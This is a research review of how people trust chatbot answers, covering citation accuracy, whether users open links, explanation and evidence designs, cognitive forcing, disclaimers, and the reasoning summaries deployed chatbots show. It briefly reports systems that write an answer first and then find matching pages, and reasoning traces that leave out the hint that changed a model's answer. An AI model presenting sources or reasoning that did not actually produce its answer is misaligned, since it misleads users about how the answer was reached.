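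*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines web search in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it issued on average about three queries per question, got back 43 web addresses and cited four. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a recent model from each company. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83 percent. On the prompts for which each model chose to search, an automated judge rated GPT-5.3's answers as more factual with search than without it (3.50 against 2.81 out of 5), but Claude's as slightly less factual (3.29 against 3.41).

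Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that match it. A page found this way can't have informed the answer, though it may still support it.

### How citations fail

Sometimes the link leads nowhere, just as the cases cited in the New York lawyers' brief did not exist. An invented address can be hard to tell from the address of a real page that has gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test that tries each address and looks up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The test counts a dead address as invented if the archive has no copy. The paper calls this count a lower bound, but gaps in the archive would push it up, because the test also counts real pages that vanished before anyone archived them.

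Invented links are now rare. Amani and colleagues estimate that 1 to 2 percent of cited links are invented, both in the donated conversations and in their tests of models released between February and May 2026.

Two other failures are more common and harder to notice. A citation may link to a real page that doesn't support the claim, or a true claim may be linked to the wrong page. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and had language models judge whether each page supported them. The models' judgements matched human ones 93 percent of the time. The citation directly after a claim supported it only 30 to 46 percent of the time. Some of the other claims had support on a page cited elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support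 on any page the search returned, and these claims were the least factual, scoring 2.84 out of 5. Claims supported by ChatGPT's nearest citation scored 3.47.

These figures are shares of claims, not citations. A claim may have no citation of its own, so the figures don't mean most links are wrong. But a user who wants to confirm a particular sentence will often have to look beyond the nearest link.

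The problem may grow when several models pass notes to each other, as in "deep research" systems that write long reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three such systems. In two of them, the main error shifted from invented content to citation errors at later stages, which would fit with claims becoming separated from their sources as the models pass them on. In the third, invented content was the main error throughout.

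### Two predictions

Citations might help because people check them. If so, they should raise acceptance of right answers and lower acceptance of wrong ones, and an irrelevant source should have little effect. Or citations might inflate trust because people take a link as a sign of quality without checking it, in which case a useless link should raise trust almost as much as a good one. Kim and colleagues' experiment gave some support to both predictions. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although most participants never opened any.

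### Links that few people open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Each of the 303 participants asked a website ten questions of their own and received ChatGPT's answers, cut to at most three sentences, with zero, one or five numbered citations. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched each answer. For some participants, they replaced the cited addresses with ones from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page on an unrelated topic. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10, and the site recorded whether they hovered over a citation to see its address.

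People trusted answers with citations more, by at most about one point on a ten-point scale. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones.

The paper's abstract also states that even random citations raised trust. But the body directly compares random citations with none only where people had checked the citation, and there they made no difference (7.55 with a random citation, 7.73 with none). People checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10 percent.

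Irrelevant citations lowered average trust even though people checked few of them, possibly because a single check affects more than one rating. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, and someone who finds a page about cookery cited for the distance to the Moon may well trust later answers less.

Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they already have doubts. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that people lost trust because of what they found when they checked. The experiment can't show whether citations made anyone's trust more accurate, because nobody recorded which answers were right.

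Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults. Reference links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and invalid links, including broken and invented ones, raised both as much as valid links did. Invented links may pass for good ones more easily than random links do, because an invented address can look suited to the question, while an address taken from someone else's question often looks wrong. The study is the clearest evidence for the inflation prediction, although it too concerns attitudes and not whether people accept right and wrong answers.

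People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may not check its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot with poor references. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the figures agree with those from the larger studies.

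A simple calculation shows how little checking at this level can achieve. Suppose people accept a share $w$ of wrong answers without citations, that an unchecked citation raises this by $b$, and that people check a share $q$ of answers and always catch the error when they do. They then accept $(1-q)(w+b)$ of the wrong answers, which is an improvement only if

$$b < \frac{q\,w}{1-q}$$

If we assume Ding's checking rate of 9.8 percent and that people initially accept 60 percent of wrong answers, citations do net harm when leaving them unchecked raises that acceptance rate by more than 6.5 percentage points. This limit would be higher if people check wrong answers more often than right ones. But many checks will miss the error, since a check may be only a glance at the address, and that would lower the limit.

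Even people who check an answer may use a poor source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool during the experiment, but overreliance persisted. Some participants checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot.

### Evidence on the same page

People read far more evidence when they don't have to follow a link to get it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers, not professional fact-checkers, to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents beside each verdict without leaving the page. A third of them also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a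 third saw only the verdict and its certainty score. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

This time, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Overall, participants used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. This gap of about 38 points was similar across the kinds of explanation, at 39 points with the uncertainty explanation and 37 with the other two displays.

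The explanations replaced some of the reading. Of the participants without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one. In their comments, participants described using explanations as summaries and noticing when an explanation didn't match the evidence. They reported using explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5 percent of decisions) than when it was wrong (48.1 percent).

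People who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. Across all participants, trust correlated moderately with more agreement, as reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this experiment. Yet the paper also reports that trust correlated with less agreement within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Groups with similar averages can't produce a positive correlation overall if the correlation within each group is negative. The three negative figures average −0.29, so they probably describe the use of evidence and were placed under the wrong heading.

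Warren and colleagues gave every participant evidence, so we can't confidently attribute the 38-point gap to it. The setting also encouraged reading. The researchers told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and removed the source names, though many people wanted them. In early trials, when asked whether each claim was true, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the final version asked about the AI's verdict instead and gave people five minutes per claim.

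*To Believe or Not To Believe* compared different kinds of support directly. Its 162 participants checked 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30 percent were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. If $A$ is the share of answers people accepted and $C$ the share they judged correctly, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is

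$$w = \frac{0.3 + A - C}{0.6}$$

Together with the published averages, this gives:

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be chance, but discrimination differed widely. It was about 65 points with the article or the paragraphs and 39 with the explanation, because people who read the explanation accepted nearly everything. Overall accuracy could still be similar because accepting everything would have scored 70 percent. People who read the explanation also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts higher (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 with the article and 4.3 with the paragraphs).

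People shown the retrieved paragraphs also rejected 16 percent of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged 92 percent of answers correctly with the explanation, 89 percent with the article and 84 percent with the paragraphs. With the explanation, they would still have accepted 60 percent of the wrong answers.

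Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from the table. The researchers left out data from articles where people hadn't opened the support or, in the paragraph and explanation groups, had opened it for fewer than four of the five answers. The figures describe only people who looked at the support, so they don't predict how many people would look. The instructions also told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway, but people were mostly reading arguments for the answer when they had reason to think they were reading a check of it.

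Citations also helped users judge claims from chatbots that analyse data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a floating window with the steps and results behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. Showing the program code instead helped less with incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read.

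### Telling users which claims lack support

A system could also do some of the checking itself and report the result. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair was deliberately worse, based on partly relevant passages or on the model's memory alone. Participants then saw the pair again with one of three kinds of explanation. Source attribution listed the supporting passages, factual grounding linked each statement to its source, and information coverage named aspects the answer left out.

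Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, workers switched from the worse answer to the better one: 27 with factual grounding, 23 with source attribution and 19 with coverage. Six workers did every task and supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the small differences between the three kinds of explanation could easily reflect a few people's preferences.

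The explanations were always truthful, and those for the worse answer directly stated its fault, for example that it had "no traceable origin". Ordinary chatbots don't attach such a notice to their weak answers. Even with the notice, people failed to choose the better answer 45 percent of the time. Some preferred the clearer or more practical answer, and some thought that sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

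*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed version for scientists. It uses a language model to split both the chatbot's answer and the source papers into single claims, and then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from a paper and the text that supports it. Red cards show relevant claims that are in the papers but missing from the answer.

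Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used PaperTrail to edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration, and did a similar task with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. They trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (3.68 against 4.22 out of 7), but changed no more of its text. On a scale where 1 means leaving the draft untouched, they averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. They also found PaperTrail harder to use (4.48 against 5.05).

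Time pressure was probably a large part of the reason. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and each new answer took about 90 seconds to appear. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The study also measured reliance by counting changed words rather than remaining errors, so someone who checked the draft carefully and found it sound would get the same score as someone who never read it.

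The matching can also go wrong. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their claim extraction method on two collections of scientific text, it recovered 62 percent of the reference claims in one and 88 percent in the other. A missing match might therefore be an error in PaperTrail, not in the answer.

### When checking wins

The prediction that links inflate trust is more accurate for ordinary chatbot links. Links raise trust, but people open few of them, and in the largest study invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. Kim and colleagues' result is the main exception, though their links were real and mostly accurate. The other prediction is more accurate when people read the evidence. People caught far more errors when they read a source, or a few paragraphs of it, than when they read a model's explanation.

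Where the evidence appears seems to matter more than whether people know they should check the answers. Ouyang and Narechania's students and Warren's participants all had to assess an AI's answers, but the students rarely opened references that led to other websites, while most of Warren's participants opened every document. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A direct test would give one group links to the passages, show another group the same passages next to the answer, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

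Evidence on the page also has to contain the relevant fact, and readers need time to use it. PaperTrail's users mostly lacked that time. If current chatbots quoted the nearest cited source beside every sentence, readers would find the support they needed less than half the time.

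## Why do people accept explanations of wrong answers, and which designs help?

People accept more wrong answers when the model gives an argument for them, and they catch more errors when the answer comes with good evidence. Researchers have proposed four reasons why people accept wrong answers. People may feel that checking isn't worth the effort. The explanation may contain nothing that helps them check the answer. Fluent text may feel true. Or people may take any explanation, whatever its content, as a sign that the system is competent.

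### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice and not an unavoidable weakness. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, though not necessarily consciously. In a simple version of this choice, let $a$ be the accuracy that the user expects from the system, $d$ the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, $V$ the value of having the right answer instead of a wrong one, and $e$ the effort of checking, in the same units as $V$. Checking is worthwhile when

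$$(1-a)\,d\,V > e$$

Suppose a system that solves mazes is right 80 percent of the time, a right answer earns the user 50 cents, and checking corrects 90 percent of errors. The expected gain from checking is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 50, or 9 cents. If solving a large maze takes 30 cents' worth of effort, the user will accept the system's answer unchecked. If the system also highlights its path, and following the path takes only 4 cents' worth of effort, the user will check. In a small maze that takes 3 cents' worth of effort to solve, the user would check even without the highlighted path.

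Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, after a simulated AI, usually 80 percent accurate, suggested one. Some also saw the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) and made no difference in the smallest (10 by 10), which fits the effort account. It also made no difference in the medium ones (25 by 25), where the researchers had expected it to help. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance at any size, presumably because following a long list of moves by eye also takes effort. In the largest mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In one version,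 the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

These conditions are unusually favourable, because a chatbot's argument for a wrong answer rarely contains an error as visible as a wall. The inequality also implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate system. If the system in the example were right 98 percent of the time, the expected gain from checking would fall to 0.9 cents, too little to make even the highlighted path worth following. It would then be sensible for people not to check, and they would accept nearly all of the few errors that remained.

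### Explanations that let people verify

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical problem, which may take very long to find but is quick to check. For a single decision, they consider the explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant.

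Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. This was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld applied the labels to studies whose results were already known. They also classed expert-written arguments about LSAT questions as not allowing verification, but ChatGPT-5's comments on LSAT questions were later associated with a large gain in accuracy. So it's hard to tell in advance which explanations will count as allowing verification.

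One of the researchers' thought experiments may explain the LSAT result. Suppose someone asks which of a maze's three exits is closest. They could check the answer by comparing the shortest paths to all three exits, but not by looking at a path to just one. ChatGPT-5 had likewise commented on every answer option, not just the one it chose.

Users cannot verify the answers to some questions. For example, a system may recommend lending to two applicants with identical details, and then one repays and the other defaults. If researchers count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, a bank officer who follows both recommendations has relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer's strategy, which is appropriate if the officer follows the system whenever it is likely to do better than the officer would. By that standard, many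 of the wrong answers that people accept in experiments are not mistakes in judgement, although designers still have to deal with the errors.

### Fluency and the appearance of competence

The effort and verification accounts explain more easily why an explanation might fail to help than why it would do harm, since users could ignore one they found useless or too long to check.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which the presence of explanations improves. If so, even a useless explanation should make people accept more answers. The same information should also be more persuasive when it is better written, if fluency matters.

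A study at Delft University of Technology provides evidence on both ideas and also tests a popular proposal, letting people question the system about its output. Participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right about 70 percent of them. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis (Aishwarya, 2023), reported on 245 people in four groups. One group got no explanation. Another got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as how much each detail had mattered and what would have to change to reverse the recommendation. The other two got the same explanations in a conversation, choosing questions from buttons, and for one of these groups the conversation also referred to the reasons they had given for their first decision. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He,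 Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) added results for 61 more people, who typed questions to an assistant based on GPT-4 that could use the same five explanation methods.

| | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 43% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% | 34 min |
| Conversation with buttons | 60% | 77% | 67% | 52 min |
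| Conversation about the user's reasons | 52% | 74% | 64% | 45 min |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 48% | 89% | 63% | 62 min |

Every form of explanation made people give up right answers more often. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, and all of them did worse than the AI alone. People who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long on the study as those with no explanation and were one percentage point more accurate.

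These results are hard to explain by a lack of effort alone, because people put in plenty of effort and still accepted wrong advice. The interface required them to open at least two explanations per applicant, so they spent time on them, but the explanations contained nothing that could settle whether the applicant would repay.

The evidence about fluency is weaker. People who talked to GPT-4 gave up right answers significantly more often than dashboard users, but not significantly more often than people who used the conversation with buttons. The GPT-4 users could also type freely and took longer, so better prose is only one possible cause. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the percentages are rough. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. In support of this, the GPT-4 group was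 the worst at identifying the details that most influenced the AI's recommendations. But they did not report more trust than the other groups with explanations.

The written maze directions are the clearest evidence against the competence account, because they were an explanation but didn't make people accept more wrong suggestions than they did without one. However, participants in the maze studies had practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether they had been right. They probably had a fair idea of its accuracy, so an explanation had less influence on their impression of it. The loan participants had only a tutorial and a practice example.

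All four accounts fit the inequality. An explanation that is easy to check lowers $e$, and one that allows verification raises $d$. Fluency and the appearance of competence would raise $a$, the accuracy the user expects. If the highlighted path convinces someone that the maze system is right 95 percent of the time instead of 80, the expected gain from checking drops from 9 cents to about 2, less than the 4 cents it costs to follow the path. So an explanation could be easy to check and still discourage checking. A direct test would repeat the loan study and tell half of the participants after each decision whether the AI had been right.

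### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca and colleagues call such measures cognitive forcing and tried three of them with an AI. In one, people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. The simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75 percent of the meals. When it missed, people chose as follows:

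| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Suggestion, explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all meals, 57 percent of people chose the right ingredient with forcing and 56 percent without it. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72 to about 67 percent.

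The three versions did not differ measurably, so the study can't show that answering first is better than waiting. People who had to click to see the suggestion may have accepted fewer wrong ones partly because they sometimes never looked. Answering first is not enough by itself, since all the loan participants did it, as did people in most of the experiments that found overreliance.

Participants found the forcing designs somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average differences in trust and willingness to use the system were too small to be sure of. The claim rests more on the finding that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, a correlation that could reflect differences between people rather than between designs.

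Some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people high and low in this trait choose the right ingredient to remove. But only those high in it became measurably better at the whole task, which included picking the best replacement (from 2 to 11 percent, compared with from 3 to 6 percent for the others).

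A gentler approach has the AI respond to the user's own reasoning. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that built on people's reasons for an investment decision with one that only made recommendations. Building on people's reasons led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with their own thinking, but the recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. In the loan study, referring to people's own reasons had no measurable benefit.

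### Leaving part of the explanation out

A partial explanation gives users some of the reasoning and leaves them to complete it, which should make them think about the answer. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with a length given for each link. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

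Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The part left out seems to have been useful for checking, so the results give little reason to choose a partial explanation when a full one is available, although the researchers see partial ones as promising for fields such as medical diagnosis. This fits the verification account better than the idea that people mainly need a push to think. Withholding part of an explanation might still be worth trying where full ones persuade more than they inform, as with the loans, but neither task here was like that. People high in need for cognition again benefited more from the explanations.

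### Saying how sure the model is

A chatbot can also express doubt in ordinary words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

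Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. But the difference between doubt and certainty is very large, and much larger than the 12-point effect that a sentence of certainty or doubt had at the end of a model's reasoning, perhaps because these phrases come right before the answer.

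Whether such phrases help depends on where the model uses them. Suppose an expression of doubt lowers acceptance by $\Delta$ points, whether the answer is right or wrong, and that the model attaches it to a share $h_w$ of its wrong answers and $h_r$ of its right ones. Discrimination then rises by

$$\Delta\,(h_w - h_r)$$

Changing the wording from "I'm fairly sure" to "I'm not sure, maybe" lowers users' acceptance of an answer by 64 percentage points. If the doubtful wording accompanies half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers widens by about 26 points. If it accompanies 30 percent of both, the gap stays the same and acceptance of both falls by about 19 points.

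The same formula shows a weakness in the permanent disclaimers that many chatbots display. A warning on every answer makes both shares equal to 1, so it gives no clue about which answers are wrong. It can help people discriminate between right and wrong answers only if it makes them check and they are able to do so.

### Less overreliance without better judgement

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer against two other designs with 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT logic questions and made two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers supplied right and wrong advice on the LSAT questions about equally often.

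One group saw only the advice, which included an explanation. A second group saw the advice with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with words coloured pink or red if the model had given them a low probability when writing them. The fourth saw an argument that led to the answer without stating it, or a calculation without its last step.

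Coloured words can be confusing. A model may give a word a low probability just because there were several good ways to continue the sentence, and the low probability is then little guide to whether the claim is true. Bo and colleagues did not explain to participants how they had chosen the colours.

On the LSAT questions, when people's first answer differed from the advice, they switched to it this often:

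| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Coloured words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Bo and colleagues conclude that the designs reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow right advice. With coloured words, people followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but they also followed right advice 14 points less often. They had become more sceptical of all the advice, and the four-point improvement in telling right advice from wrong could easily be due to chance.

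The estimates about jars show this more clearly. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved their estimate towards it fell from 85 to 57 percent for bad advice and from 91 to 67 percent for good advice.

The reported lack of improvement partly reflects the study's small size. Leaving the LSAT answer unstated roughly doubled the difference between how often participants followed right and wrong advice. This might be a real benefit, but confirming it would take more participants. The researchers measure appropriate reliance by the ratio of these two rates, and only the disclaimer improved it significantly (p = 0.04). But they ran 12 tests of this ratio across the two tasks, so that result could well be luck. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ measurably between the groups.

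If the disclaimer's benefit is real, the formula may explain why it appeared with the LSAT questions and not with the jars. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, which they could do for an LSAT question by rereading the text. They couldn't count all the beans in a jar because some were hidden behind others.

The disclaimer also added the least time, with people spending about as long on the advice as they did without the disclaimer. Coloured words took them longer, and with the unfinished calculation they spent nearly twice as long relative to their first attempt. Participants rated the advice as less helpful in all three designs, and coloured words also made it seem less accurate. Across the LSAT groups, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice, so their confidence would not have alerted them to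 the mistake.

### Marking suspect steps

A more ambitious way to make checking easier is to have software look for errors first. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for long reasoning traces. The tool splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each claim depends on.

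The tool then checks factual claims by searching the web for evidence. For logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises. In the researchers' example, a model calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992, but it was 1990. The next step, subtracting 1992 from 2025, follows logically from the wrong date, so the tool needs the web search to find the mistake. A diagram then shows which later steps depend on the faulty one.

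When the search finds conflicting evidence or none, the tool marks the claim as an error. This catches more real mistakes but also produces false alarms, which the user has to identify by reading the evidence. The translation into formulas can also contain errors. A flawed step does not always lead to a wrong answer, since models often correct mistakes later in a trace.

Chen and colleagues had sixteen people use the tool in interviews, and report that it helped the participants understand traces and find faulty steps. The interviews can't show whether people accept fewer wrong answers when they use the tool. It also needs the full trace, but the major chatbots mostly show summaries.

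*Criticality* describes a similar tool for decisions, which finds evidence about each claim and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a comparison with ChatGPT 5 Pro, 13 people gave better reasons for their decisions with the tool. Better reasons may not lead to better decisions, but the tool does show users contradictory evidence, which a one-sided justification leaves out.

### What friction costs

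Most of these designs slow people down, and the time spent per error avoided grows as systems improve. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 95 are right. A 30-second wait before each answer adds 50 minutes in total. If the wait reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, the combined effect of Buçinca's three designs, people accept 0.8 fewer errors, which is about an hour of waiting for each error avoided. If people's accuracy when the system is right also drops by 5 points, as the meal experiment's averages imply, they will get nearly five more of those answers wrong.

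An hour of delay for each error avoided may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for most questions people ask a chatbot, and they would probably turn the delay off or switch to a product without one. These experiments could not observe that, because participants had to use the design they were given, usually for less than an hour. Disclaimers have a milder version of this problem. Bo and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time, but their participants saw only four pieces of advice, probably too few to show it.

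A design that makes users more suspicious still needs to make checking easier. Scientists who used PaperTrail trusted the model's text less but kept just as much of it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the burden of checking.

A more efficient design would slow people down only on answers that the system flags as doubtful. Suppose it flags 20 of the 100 answers, including three of the five errors. Users then wait 10 minutes in total, which works out to about 21 minutes for each error avoided, a third of the earlier figure. Bansal's adaptive explanations worked on a similar principle but did not make people more accurate, so an interruption has to come with something to check, such as the passage that a doubtful claim depends on. Users would still receive the two unflagged errors without delay or warning.

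## What do deployed systems show, and what is known about trust in everyday use?

The chatbots people use in late 2026 do little to make them pause before relying on an answer. They provide summaries of the model's reasoning, links to sources and general warnings about mistakes, but users decide whether to look at any of these.

### How much reasoning users see

Paying ChatGPT users can set how long the model thinks, from "Instant" up to "Pro". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a reply may now begin while the model is still thinking, with more detail to follow. Reasoning that occurs after the reply begins can't have shaped its opening, so the usual assumption that the answer follows from a completed trace doesn't fully hold.

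OpenAI does not release its models' reasoning traces, but developers who build products on the models can request summaries. In a sample from the company's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers Paris. The summary calls this a well-known fact, then mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm. A reader might gather that the question was easy for the model, but the summary contains nothing they can check.

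According to Anthropic's current help pages, users of the Claude app can raise the model's effort level or turn on thinking. An older help page, *Using extended thinking*, describes a timer and a section above the answer that opens to show a summary of the model's thinking. The summary sometimes breaks off with a message that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in the thinking as risky. According to *Thinking*, an Anthropic guide for developers, a different model writes the summaries, and no setting returns the original trace. With the newest Claude models, developers receive a summary only if they ask for one.

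Users therefore read one model's account of another model's trace, and information can be lost both when the trace is written and when it is summarized. If 40 percent of traces mentioned the influence that decided the answer, and summaries kept four out of five of those mentions, users would see it in 32 percent of cases. The older help page nevertheless advised people to open the summary "to understand how Claude arrived at its conclusion". One of the models it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces usually left out the hint that had changed its answer.

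The companies give few reasons for withholding traces. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse. The newest models may also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI mentions distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's output, but only as a reason for deleting stored reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or a weaker model. Concern about distillation is probably also why the companies hide traces from users.

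OpenAI has also presented summaries as a benefit to users. When it made them more detailed for o3-mini in February 2025, a spokesperson promised "more clarity and confidence in its responses", iClarified reported. Of these two benefits, only confidence has experimental support. Summaries raised trust in Fernandes's LSAT experiment but did not improve anyone's score.

Google's Gemini also seems to show summaries instead of full traces, according to Palod and colleagues.

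### Links and warnings

When ChatGPT searches the web, its reply may contain citations that link to the source. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* also describes a "Sources" button, which opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links, so a page on the list may not support anything in the answer. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported that some users had to open a menu to find the button. Perplexity, an AI search service, puts numbered citations in the text by default, according to the marketing firm WebFX.

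OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open a source and check that it supports the answer. This is good advice because the nearest citation often doesn't support the answer, but an extra menu makes the advice slightly harder to follow.

The other warnings are just as general. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users that "confidence isn't reliability" and advises them to treat ChatGPT's output as a first draft. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude can write things that look correct but are very mistaken. Neither of OpenAI's two help pages describes a confidence score that would show users which answers to doubt.

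### Statements of good intentions

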